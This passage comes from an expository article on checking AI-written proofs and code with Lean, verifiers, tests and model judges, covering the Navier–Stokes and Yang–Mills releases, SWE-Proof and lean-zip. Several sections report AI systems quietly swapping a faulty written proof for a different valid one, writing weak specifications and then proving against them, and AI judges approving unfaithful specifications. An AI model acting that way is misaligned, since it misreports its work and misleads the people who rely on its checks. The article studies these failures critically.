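Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could take over part of this work. They chose 50 problems from miniF2F, which contains mostly school-level competition problems, and 50 from ProofNet, which takes its problems from undergraduate textbooks. Each problem had three Lean versions, one by a person, one by GPT-4.1 and one by the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Two people independently ranked the three versions, with ties allowed, and the researchers compared the two people's rankings with each other and with those of model judges.

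The two people often disagreed. They gave identical rankings for 38% of the miniF2F problems and 22% of the ProofNet ones. If there were no ties, two random rankings would match one time in six. When pairs of versions were compared, the two people agreed on about 70% of them.

The model judges worked in several ways. In the simplest, the model gave one overall score after seeing any error messages from Lean. In the most detailed, it assessed nine separate properties, such as whether the quantifiers ("for every", "there is"), the constants and the operators matched the original. The researchers averaged these into three broader marks, added a mark for whether the code compiled, and combined the four as

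> score = *w*₁ × logical preservation + *w*₂ × mathematical consistency + *w*₃ × formal quality + *w*₄ × formal validity

where the weights add up to 1 and were equal in this test. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the two people.

| Judge | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| The other person | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, nine properties | 69% and 60% | 75% and 71% |
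| GPT-5.4, one overall score | 59% and 59% | 61% and 63% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, nine properties | 73% and 64% | 69% and 69% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, nine properties | 47% and 49% | 60% and 48% |

Dividing the question into nine parts clearly helped the better models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such judges can reach the level of agreement between people. With 150 pairs in each collection, the margin of error is at least seven percentage points, so the best models are hard to distinguish from a person. But the people disagreed on about three pairs in ten, so they are a modest standard.

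Ranking statements is also different from deciding whether to accept them, since a judge can order three versions correctly and still approve the best of them when all three are wrong. The study doesn't give a false acceptance rate, and the averaged score would be a poor basis for one. Formal quality and formal validity together make up half the score, and neither depends on the original text. A statement with entirely the wrong mathematics could score 0 for mathematical consistency and 1 for everything else, which averages 0.75. A faithful but clumsy statement could get the same score by losing every mark for formal quality. A single substantive mismatch should be a reason to reject a statement, whatever its average score.

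In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code and 45,000 verified declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, other AI systems had done most of the checking of whether the Lean versions were faithful to the textbooks. Members of the Lean community then read parts of the result. Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent read the algebraic geometry text and concluded that the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

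These were forum comments about particular books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection. For the book McCarthy read, though, the automated check seems to have done almost nothing to exclude unfaithful statements. Compilation didn't exclude them either, since all the code Meta counted as verified had compiled in Lean.

### A wrong proof translated into a right one

A faithful statement does not ensure a faithful proof. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a theorem simple enough to check by hand, that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof, which gives −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, concludes that

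> *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²

and adds that both factors are nonnegative for the permitted values of *x*. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *x*³ + *x*² − *x* − 1, which is a different polynomial. At *x* = 0 it equals −1, while *p*(0) is 1. The remark about the factors is wrong as well, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1.

The researchers gave this proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid proof with the roots corrected. The true factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), a square multiplied by a factor that is nonnegative when *x* ≥ −1. A Lean proof along these lines might be

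```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The line beginning `have` states the correct factorisation, and `ring` confirms it. With the faulty factorisation in its place, `ring` would fail and the file would not compile. The model therefore could not meet the request for a faithful translation that also compiled. It produced a file that compiled but was not faithful to the proof. Someone who saw only the faulty proof and a message that Lean had verified "it" would have believed the wrong factorisation.

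Translation into Lean can also change a correct proof. In another exchange, the researchers supplied a proof that tr(*A*²), the sum of the diagonal entries of *A*², is never negative if *A* is a real symmetric matrix. Their argument first changed coordinates to make *A* diagonal. The Lean version skipped that step and used the fact that symmetry makes the trace a sum of squares. Both arguments are valid, but the Lean proof doesn't check the change of coordinates.

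These single exchanges show that such substitutions happen, but not how often. They happen because a typical system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. If the written proof is wrong, the system can finish only by proving the theorem differently. This is another case of selection pressure, but here it favours valid mathematics that is unfaithful to the written proof. A user who wants to test a written proof should therefore ask for a step-by-step translation that stops and reports the first step that fails, and should forbid repairs.

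### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The same problem has arisen in one of the most prominent AI-written proofs. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and a Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that it can. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest under a smooth force and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, which would settle the versions of the problem labelled C and D in the official description. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean formalisation. GPT-6 Astra produced the formalisation in 17 hours once the agents had an argument. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

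The repository presents the code as a formalisation of the results in OpenAI's paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the paper and published their findings on 6 October. They describe two discrepancies in detail.

One concerns an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the paper. Let *F* be a smooth function of two variables that repeats periodically in each and has an average of zero. Let *N* be the operation of taking the derivative in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). Then *N*⁻¹*F* is the function with average zero whose derivative in that direction is *F*. Write ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest size that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* attains. The two versions are

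> paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
>
> Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

where *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ don't depend on *F*. To control *m* derivatives of the result, the paper needs four extra derivatives of *F* and the Lean code needs five. Since ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅ is at least as large as ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄, the Lean bound is weaker and does not establish the one in the paper.

The difference comes from how each argument adds up a Fourier series, which writes *F* as a sum of waves, one for each pair of integers *k*. Reversing *N* can enlarge a wave's coefficient by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by about |*k*|ᵐ. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|) to the power −(*m* + 4). Combining these leaves terms of size (1 + |*k*|)⁻³, whose sum over all pairs of integers is finite, though it would not be with an exponent of −2. The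 Lean proof uses a more general lemma that requires one more derivative and leaves terms with an exponent of −4. The paper's argument for its bound is short and standard, and nothing here suggests that the bound is false, but the kernel never checked it.

The other discrepancy is larger. Lemma 10.5 shows that two solutions of a certain problem must be identical, by proving that their difference is zero. On the way, the paper bounds a quantity involving pressure near the edge of a region of radius *R*. Let *B* measure the size of the difference between the solutions in that region, and let *A* measure the size of its gradient, or how rapidly it varies from place to place. Apart from constant factors, the bounds are

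> paper: [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4) *B*^(3/4)] / *R*
>
> Lean: (*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4) *B*^(3/4)

The final terms agree, but the Lean bound also depends on *A*. The paper has an inequality that bounds *B* in terms of *A*, but removing *A* from the Lean bound would require a bound on *A* in terms of *B*. The paper's argument cites a known theorem about certain integral operators, while the Lean proof uses an easier property of the same operators that requires an additional derivative. That may be why the gradient appears. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the time interval and the paper's bound holds only at almost every moment.

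Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help find these differences, with prompts that told the model they suspected a mistranslation. Such leading prompts make false alarms more likely, but the researchers also checked both texts by hand and print the relevant Lean code, so others can verify the comparison. They expect to find similar mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, but have only examined it preliminarily.

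Their paper explicitly makes no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and it does not dispute the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and merely differs from the written proof. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is compatible with everything in the comparison, but it would mean that Lean has not checked the proof the public has been reading.

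The researchers overstate the point when they write that a correct formal proof is no evidence about the written one. The formal proof shows that the theorem is true, which rules out one kind of failure, since any written proof of a false theorem must contain an error. It also supports the steps of the written proof that the Lean code follows, and two mismatched estimates in a 166-page paper don't show how many steps those are. Still, a correct conclusion is limited evidence that the argument for it is sound. The Open Proof Corpus contains faulty proofs with correct final answers.

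For now, reading the written proof is the only way to check it, and that is going slowly. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper was not written for humans and needs serious rewriting. Both describe a proof that mathematicians believe but cannot yet learn much from. A list matching each numbered result in the paper to the Lean theorem that establishes it would let readers concentrate on the results with no exact match.

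### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. In their summary, faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". One standard of comparison is the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case.

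Their argument generalises the example of the missing least number. It uses a numbered list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in *n* and nine or more other variables. For each polynomial, a text defines a number as the least *n* for which the equation "polynomial = 0" has no solution in natural numbers. The text then states the same trivial identity about *r* = 1/(*n* + 1). It makes sense only if such an *n* exists. A faithful translator, in the researchers' sense, must translate the text if *n* exists and refuse otherwise.

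To show that no program can always decide this, they use a result from the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem. For any program, there is a polynomial equation in *n* and nine unknowns that has a solution for a particular *n* exactly when the program stops on input *n*. Deciding whether some *n* leaves the equation without a solution therefore means deciding whether the program runs forever on some input.

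That question is harder than the halting problem. Suppose the translator had a device that could solve the halting problem. It could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find any input on which the program runs forever. If the program always stops, the search would never end, so the translator could never determine that it should refuse. The theorem establishes that no cleverer use of the device would work either. The researchers add more layers of "there is" and "for every" to the definition to obtain families of texts that translators cannot handle correctly even with stronger and stronger imaginary devices, which is the precise meaning of their summary.

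The theorem is about a procedure that must handle every text in an infinite family, so it doesn't show that any particular text is hard. For the equation *x* + *y* = *n*, one line of reasoning shows that the least number does not exist. For most definitions in published mathematics, other results depend on the object existing, so the author has proved that it exists or any specialist can see why it does.

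The theorem also assumes that the translator must always either translate the text or declare it untranslatable. It doesn't apply to a translator that can answer "I cannot tell whether this number exists", or to one that turns the doubt into a proof requirement for Lean to check. For example, the translator could define the number with Lean's `Nat.find` instead of `sInf`. `Nat.find` requires a proof that a suitable number exists, so the file won't compile until somebody supplies one, and the gap in the original text becomes visible. Referees do much the same when they ask an author to justify a definition. Bastounis and colleagues say they will present work on trustworthy translators in later articles, so they evidently don't think the theorem settles the question.

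The wrong factorisation, the lost minus sign and the extra derivative are ordinary discrepancies that somebody found by reading. None of the failures described so far had anything to do with undecidability. The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is always right, but it doesn't show how often a given system will mistranslate a given kind of mathematics. Researchers can find that out only by testing the system on examples.

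### The Yang–Mills release

Hardly anyone disputed that the formal statement was the right one in the Navier–Stokes case, but it was the main point of contention in OpenAI's next claim about a Millennium problem, which concerned Yang–Mills theory. Yang–Mills theory is the framework physicists use to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

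On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced rigorous existence proofs for several theories of this type. The theories included quantum chromodynamics, which describes the strong nuclear force, and what the company called a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. According to the company's timetable, quoted in the physics blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, its models had produced a written proof of Yang–Mills existence on 9 September and one for quantum chromodynamics on 18 September. Because the work was so long and complex, OpenAI waited to announce it until after the Lean formalisation of Yang–Mills existence was finished on 16 October.

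OpenAI announced the results without the proofs. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company left the release of the physics material to an outside group of five physicists (David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov). They wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before they released it.

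The group said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the group's members had checked that the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem, and that they published the code, about a million lines of it. They did not release the 1,147-page written proof at that point, and said they "do not claim to fully understand" it. Lean checked that the theorem follows from the definitions in the code, and the physicists judged whether those definitions and that theorem express the intended claim. This division of labour is sensible, because the second task requires physics expertise, which a kernel lacks. But the group's approval is evidence only that the formal statement is faithful to the intended claim, not that the written proof is correct.

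Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that the theorem is weaker than the one OpenAI announced. OpenAI said its work included a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which it called part of the Millennium problem. The official description of that problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" obtained by a compactness argument, unless other techniques also establish properties of the resulting theory, such as the mass gap and the axioms.

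A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations has at least one limit, without identifying it. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, for example, is bounded, so some selection of its terms must converge, but different selections converge to different numbers. A physicist refining approximations to Yang–Mills theory could similarly know that a limit exists without knowing whether it is the only one or whether it behaves as the theory should. Woit says OpenAI has produced exactly this sort of existence proof and has not separately established the mass gap or anything comparable. He had already wondered in October what it means for the theory to exist in infinite space if nobody knows enough about it to say whether it has a mass gap.

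He makes a similar objection to the phrase "completion of the Standard Model". The theory in question has no Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass in the Standard Model, so he thinks it has nothing to do with that model. He also considers the group's assessments of this theory and of quantum chromodynamics highly incomplete.

The reviewers see the main result differently. Mint reports that, in their judgement, OpenAI's model has cleared the first of the problem's two hurdles. Their judgement carries some weight because one of them, Jaffe, helped write the condition that Woit invokes. Witten, who wrote it with Jaffe but was not one of the reviewers, called the proof a "very important milestone", though one that is unlikely to change how physicists work. He guessed that a proof of the mass gap, which OpenAI has not claimed to have, is still far off. The physicists explained the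 secrecy by saying that they had neither expected nor asked for so important a claim, and thought it their responsibility to check it before distributing it.

The dispute is about which properties of the limit the Lean theorem asserts, and whether they are enough to satisfy the exception in the official description, which mentions the axioms as well as the mass gap. Nobody suggests that the kernel made a mistake. A specialist can settle the dispute by comparing the formal statement with Jaffe and Witten's text, without reading the rest of the million lines. The answer matters more for the announcement than for the value of the mathematics. A result can fall short of Jaffe and Witten's conditions and still be important, since they wrote that even a detailed construction in a finite volume would be a major breakthrough.

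After further criticism, the group also released the written proof. By then, others had used AI agents to write their own explanations from the Lean code, some within hours of its publication. These explanations translate a very long formal proof back into informal mathematics, and readers will have to check them against the code before relying on them.

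## Checking AI-written code by tests, reading and proof

Testing a program covers only the inputs tried, a careful reading covers the cases the reader considers, and a proof covers every input that meets the specification's assumptions. All three can still miss the same bug, and *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example.

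The task was to set an environment variable permanently on a Linux machine. A system file stores these variables one to a line, as `key=value`, so the program should replace the line for `key`, or add one if there is none. Some AI-written programs searched for a line beginning with `key` instead of `key=`. This search also finds the line for a variable called `keys`, which the program may then overwrite.

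A test on a file without such a line will pass. A reader will approve the program unless she thinks of a variable whose name begins with the same letters. A proof covers every possible file, but if the specification requires only that `key` has its new value afterwards, the faulty program can still satisfy it. To expose the bug, the specification must also require every other variable to keep its value.

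Councilman and colleagues built a verifier for programs written in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The user confirms a formal query written to resemble ordinary language, and the verifier checks the program against it. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

### How SWE-Proof specifies real software issues

Most research on verified code uses small exercises that come with a formal specification, but working programmers usually start from a vague report about a large program. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied formal checking to this kind of work, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the *patch* (code change) that the project's maintainers adopted, and with tests hidden from the AI system trying to resolve it.

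For each issue, an AI agent that could see the maintainers' patch and the hidden tests wrote a formal specification of the corrected behaviour. It also wrote two models of the relevant code, one with the fix and one with the original fault, in a language a verifier can handle. The researchers did this separately for three verifiers. Nagini uses an automatic solver to check annotated Python. Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean, also relies on a solver. The third verifier is Lean itself, where an agent writes the proofs and the kernel checks them.

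A fix usually calls existing functions, which call others in turn, and verifying them all would be infeasible. So the agent wrote axioms stating what the proof needs to assume about the existing functions. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The corrected code calls an existing function with simplification switched off, and the axiom states that the function then returns all the original points in order. The 500 Nagini specifications use 264 axioms and the Velvet ones use 80. The Lean ones use only 3, because in Lean the agent could usually define the existing function or prove the theorem for any function in its place.

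Each issue had to pass several checks before entering the collection. The verifier had to accept the fixed model, reject the faulty one, and reject at least 80% of the variants made by changing one small thing in the fixed model. Programs called the real functions on many inputs to look for violations of the axioms, and compared the fixed model's results with those of the maintainers' code. AI auditors tried to write wrong programs that met the specification, and to find cases where the specification conflicted with the issue. If any attempt succeeded, the agent had to revise its work. All 500 issues eventually passed for all three verifiers.

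### A wrong program that an ordinary test would miss

One of the issues concerns Django, a framework for building websites. When a program deletes an object from the database, Django also sets the object's identifier in memory to `None` to show that it no longer has a database row. A shortcut for deleting simple objects skipped this step, and the maintainers fixed the bug by adding one line.

The auditors attacked the Nagini specification for this issue with 20 programs. One of them clears the identifier only if it is not zero. In simplified Python, it would look like this:

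```
def fast_delete(instance):
    count = delete_row(instance.pk)
    if instance.pk != 0:
        instance.pk = None
    return count
```

The specification requires an object's identifier to be `None` after a successful deletion. If the identifier is 7, the program deletes the row and sets the identifier to `None`. If the identifier is 0, the program deletes the row but leaves the identifier at 0, so the object still seems to have a row. The verifier rejects the program because the specification covers every 64-bit integer identifier, including 0. Ma and colleagues don't report running this program against Django's tests, but a test that deletes an ordinary object, with an identifier of 1 or more, would not catch the mistake.

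The tests were also stricter than the proof in another way. An earlier version of the specification accepted a program that ignored the count returned by the deletion and instead read the database's record of the last deletion. The model didn't count reading that record as a query, although it takes a second one. One of Django's tests checks that the shortcut makes exactly one query, and a patch using a similar trick failed it. The researchers rewrote the specification so that a program has no permission to read the database's records.

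### Results for Claude Opus 4.8

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 issues with different kinds of help. Ranges in the table cover the three verifiers.

| What the model had | Patches passing the hidden tests | Passing a stricter check as well |
|---|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% | 58.2%, counterexample search |
| Also the places to change | 88.2% | – |
| Also a formal specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4%, proof and judges |
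| Also a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0%, proof and judges |
| Also a correct prose specification | 97.8% | 80.0%, counterexample search |

In the counterexample search, an AI auditor tried to write a new test that the model's patch failed and the maintainers' patch passed. Without any help, the model produced 425 patches that passed the hidden tests, and the auditor found such a test for 134 of them, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues give the share of test-passing patches as 26.8%, but that is the share of all 500 issues.

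The hidden tests had also rejected 75 patches, which brings the number of apparently wrong patches to 209. The tests accepted 134 of these, so their false acceptance rate was 64%. The rate is this high partly because a strong model makes few mistakes obvious enough for the tests to catch.

All this assumes that the auditor was right. A patch that behaves differently from the maintainers' may still be correct, since an issue can have more than one valid fix. The auditor may also have missed faults, and patches passed the audit when the search was inconclusive. An appendix says that this audit had not been run, which contradicts the results tables and may be left over from an earlier draft. In another run, where the model wrote its own prose specifications, the search overturned a similar share of the patches that had passed the tests. The paper gives this share as 29% in one place and 32%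 in another.

With a correct formal specification, the share of patches passing the hidden tests rose from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. Part of the gain came from knowing where to make the change, because the specification names the functions involved. A model told only the location scored 88.2% in the table, 6.9 points lower than with the specification. But in four location-only runs reported in an appendix, the model scored between 91.4% and 93.0%, which reduces the specification's benefit to about four points. The benefit was positive in all four runs, so it is probably real.

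The prose specifications used restricted English, with sentences such as "when X happens, the system shall do Y". They led to the highest pass rate on the hidden tests, but the counterexample search found counterexamples to 18% of the patches that passed. The researchers conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct.

Their evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. Prose specifications narrowed the gap considerably, since the counterexample search had overturned 31.5% of the test-passing patches written without a specification. The checks also differed between the two kinds of specification. For the formal ones, the verifier checked a model of the patch, and AI judges decided whether the patch matched that model. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that none of the formally verified patches went through the counterexample search.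 It might have found faults in those patches too.

The ten-point gain did not carry over to larger changes either. The researchers repeated the experiment on 242 issues from SWE-bench Pro, where the maintainers' patches add or change an average of nine functions, compared with two in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 61.2% of these issues without help, 55.8% to 59.9% with a correct formal specification and 73.1% with a prose one. The formal specifications typically modelled only one or two functions, and the researchers suspect that they drew the model's attention away from the rest of the change. The prose specifications could include more of the required behaviour because nobody had to model it formally. When the researchers ran the counterexample search on the patches written without help, the share of issues counted as resolved fell from 61.2% to 17.4%.

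No formal specification of this kind was possible for another 22 SWE-bench Pro issues. Most of their patches only renamed or moved code, so a specification of what the functions compute could not distinguish the new version from the old one.

### Specifications the model wrote itself

In practice, somebody has to write the specification first. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specification and verified a program against it, its patches were no more likely to pass the hidden tests than those it wrote without a specification. Over four runs with Nagini, the pass rate averaged a quarter of a point lower with a specification than without.

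In a separate experiment, the model had only to write a specification and a program that met it. With Nagini, the verifier accepted the program in all but two of 2,000 attempts. Three AI auditors, who could run programs through the verifier and test the axioms on the real code, then judged each specification. A majority of them approved 46% of the Nagini specifications, 60% of the Velvet ones and 61% of the Lean ones, an average of 56%. The usual fault was that the specification left out part of what the issue required. When a model can nearly always prove that its program meets its own specification, such a proof is almost no evidence that the specification is right.

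Results also varied between runs. In four Nagini runs, the model wrote an acceptable specification every time for 24% of the issues, only some of the time for about half, and never for 28%.

Another Django issue shows how a proof can succeed when a test fails. A web form crashed if a visitor entered an enormous year, such as 1234567821345678. The code already handled impossible dates by returning the numbers as text. The model extended this to enormous years, so the form returned "1234567821345678-1-1" instead of crashing. The model's specification represented every such fallback as the number 1, whatever its text, so no proof against it could show whether the text was right. Nagini accepted the program at the first attempt, but the patch failed the hidden tests because the maintainers had handled enormous years differently.

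Checking these specifications was more useful than having the model write them. Ma and colleagues took the Nagini specifications from the runs in which the model also wrote a patch, and had a stronger model audit them without seeing the patches or test results. The patch failed the hidden tests in 2.1% of cases where the specification had passed the audit and 22.3% of cases where it had not. Some of this difference may arise because difficult issues make both bad specifications and bad patches more likely. The audit also rejected 58% of the specifications whose patches had passed the tests, so it is far from a direct test of the patch.

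### Model judges that read without running code

The same runs also tested models that review code by reading it. After a submission had passed the verifier and the hidden tests, three AI judges received the issue, the specification, the verified program and the patch. They had to decide whether the program and the patch behaved the same way, and whether the specification faithfully captured the issue. Unlike the specification auditors, they apparently had no tools for running anything.

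In the four Nagini runs, these judges considered 1,693 submissions and rejected six, all because the program and the patch behaved differently. They did not object to any specification. The later audit, which did use tools, examined essentially the same specifications and found about 56% of them, or some 950, unfaithful. If the audit was right, the judges accepted nearly all the unfaithful specifications.

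The two groups applied slightly different standards. The model's instructions did not require a specification to be exhaustive as long as it represented the issue's intent, and the judges may have been just as lenient. The audit required the specification to cover everything the issue asked for, and used a stronger model. Even so, the judges approved some very weak specifications. For the Django deletion issue, the model's specification required only that the identifier be `None` afterwards and that the returned count not be negative. A program could have met it by clearing the identifier and returning 0 without deleting anything. All three judges accepted the specification as faithful, each with a stated confidence of 0.95.

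The model's patch for that issue was correct and identical to the maintainers'. The verifier had twice rejected the accompanying program, but both times over Nagini's rules on permission to read data, not over anything related to Django. In this case, the proof and the judges' approval added little evidence that the patch was correct.

The judges' low rejection rate is weak evidence of how well they compared programs with patches. They confirmed 99.5% of 4,987 submissions across all the runs, but nobody has measured how many should have been confirmed.

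The tendency to approve may come from the task rather than from reading itself. In the later audit, judges were told to look for faults, and 394 of their 5,864 definite votes had no usable evidence from running anything. Those 394 votes favoured rejection by four to one. As with proof graders, the way the question is put seems to influence whether judges err towards approval or rejection.

### What the axioms and audits leave unproved

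Even with a correct specification, the verifier in SWE-Proof checks a model of the patch, not the patch itself. Whether the result applies to the real program depends on the axioms, the specification and the match between model and patch. Tests and reading have to support all three, so the researchers say they have not proved their central claim, that a patch matching a verified model will resolve the issue.

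The Matplotlib axiom states that the existing function never loses a point with simplification switched off. If that were false, the proof about the plot's edges would still pass, but the real plot might still be cut off. To look for such failures, the researchers recorded 25.7 million observations of real functions across both collections and found no violation of an axiom in any issue they admitted.

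Ma and colleagues also compared the models with the maintainers' code on about 188 million inputs and found no disagreement. The comparison for the Nagini version of the Django deletion issue used 100,000 inputs. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.003% of inputs generated in the same way would produce a disagreement, but this gives no bound for inputs the generator rarely or never produces. The comparison is weaker for Velvet and Lean because their models cannot run as Python, so an agent first has to translate them. Ma and colleagues call this translation the weakest link in their guarantee.

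AI auditors also did most of the checking of the specifications against the issues. The researchers inspected some by hand and found them correct, but they don't say how many, so there is no human estimate of the error rate. They have since revised 449 of the 500 Nagini specifications, so the published results are largely for earlier versions.

Some specifications also gave the model information it could not have got from the issue. In one issue, a person reported that a threshold in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, could exceed 1 and suggested capping it. The maintainers instead set the threshold to infinity, and the hidden tests require that value, so a specification that agrees with the tests must reveal an answer that contradicts the report. The researchers allowed such disclosures in 11 to 37 of the 500 specifications, depending on the verifier, and describe the results with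 supplied specifications as an upper bound.

### Two bugs outside the proofs of lean-zip

The software in SWE-Proof was ordinary Python, but lean-zip is written and verified in Lean. Ten AI agents built it as a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

> decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem would also hold for two functions that copied the data unchanged, but the project has further proofs about the compression format and its checksums. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker can supply any file.

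*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from spring 2026, describes an attempt to break the program. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked Claude to look for faults. Claude relied mainly on *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs to find crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105.8 million times. Claude found two bugs this way, both of which a malicious 156-byte ZIP file could trigger.

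The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. Each archive records the size of its compressed data, and the program requested that much memory without checking it against the actual file size. If a tiny file listed a size of several exabytes, the program ran out of memory and crashed. The agents had proved nothing about this part of the program. They would have needed a specification of how it should handle a false size, which the theorem about compressing and decompressing data does not provide.

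The second bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests *n* + 24 bytes of memory, using 64-bit arithmetic that starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the calculation becomes

> (2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23

The runtime therefore reserves about 23 bytes but allows the program to read far more into them, overwriting whatever is stored next in memory. When the author wrote, this fault affected every version of Lean 4 and a proposed fix was pending. A proof about lean-zip could not have revealed it, because the runtime is part of the trusted base. OpenAI's models later found a different memory fault in the same runtime.

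Claude found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. The author considers this the more remarkable result and compares it with earlier random testing of CompCert, a verified compiler, which found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. For lean-zip, however, the result may be largely due to the Lean language. Claude attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system and its rules for recursion, which also protect programs that have no theorems about their output. Fuzzing for crashes would not usually reveal that a program had decompressed a file into the wrong data, so the absence of crashes is better evidence of memory safety than of the correctness that the theorem guarantees.

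## Checking a program's specification

A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. Anyone who relies on verified code therefore has to check the specification separately, and a verifier can do only part of that check.

### Specifying a sort

In the earlier sorting example, the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A program that always returns [1, 2, 3] also meets it.

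Requiring the output to have the same items as the input excludes both programs, but only if "the same items" takes account of repeats. If it means merely that every item in either list also occurs in the other, a program may turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. Lean's relation `Perm` (for "permutation") counts repeats, so a correct specification is

```
def SortSpec (input output : List Int) : Prop :=
  output.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ output.Perm input
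```

The first condition requires each item to be no larger than any item after it. For any input, exactly one list meets both conditions, so any two programs that satisfy the specification return the same output. The programs may still differ in ways the specification doesn't cover, such as speed.

A slightly different task can need another condition. HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python exercises, includes *sort_third*, which asks for a program that sorts only the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the others in place. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies it with three conditions: the output is a permutation of the input, the items at the other positions stay the same, and the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on ascend. Without the second condition, a program that sorts the entire list would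 pass. It would turn [9, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7] into [1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9], where the items at positions 0, 3 and 6 are 1, 5 and 9. The correct output is [4, 1, 2, 7, 5, 6, 9].

### Too weak, too strong or contradictory

Most specifications combine a precondition *P* on the input with a postcondition *Q* that relates input and output. A program *C* meets the specification if

> for every input *x* that satisfies *P*(*x*), the output *y* = *C*(*x*) satisfies *Q*(*x*, *y*)

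A specification is *too weak* if it permits an output that the user would reject, or if its precondition leaves out inputs that the program needs to handle. It is *too strong* if it forbids an output that the user would accept. It *contradicts itself* if no output can satisfy it for some permitted input. Replacing ≤ with < in the sorting specification creates such a contradiction. For [3, 1, 3], the output would have to contain 3 twice and also be strictly ascending. Tests that use only lists without repeats will not expose the mistake.

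When a specification is too strong, correct programs fail, and somebody will probably investigate. A contradictory postcondition makes every program fail if the verifier also requires programs to finish. No input satisfies a contradictory precondition, such as "*x* is above 5 and below 3", so every program passes. Correct programs also pass a weak specification, so to expose it somebody has to try a wrong program or output and see whether it passes.

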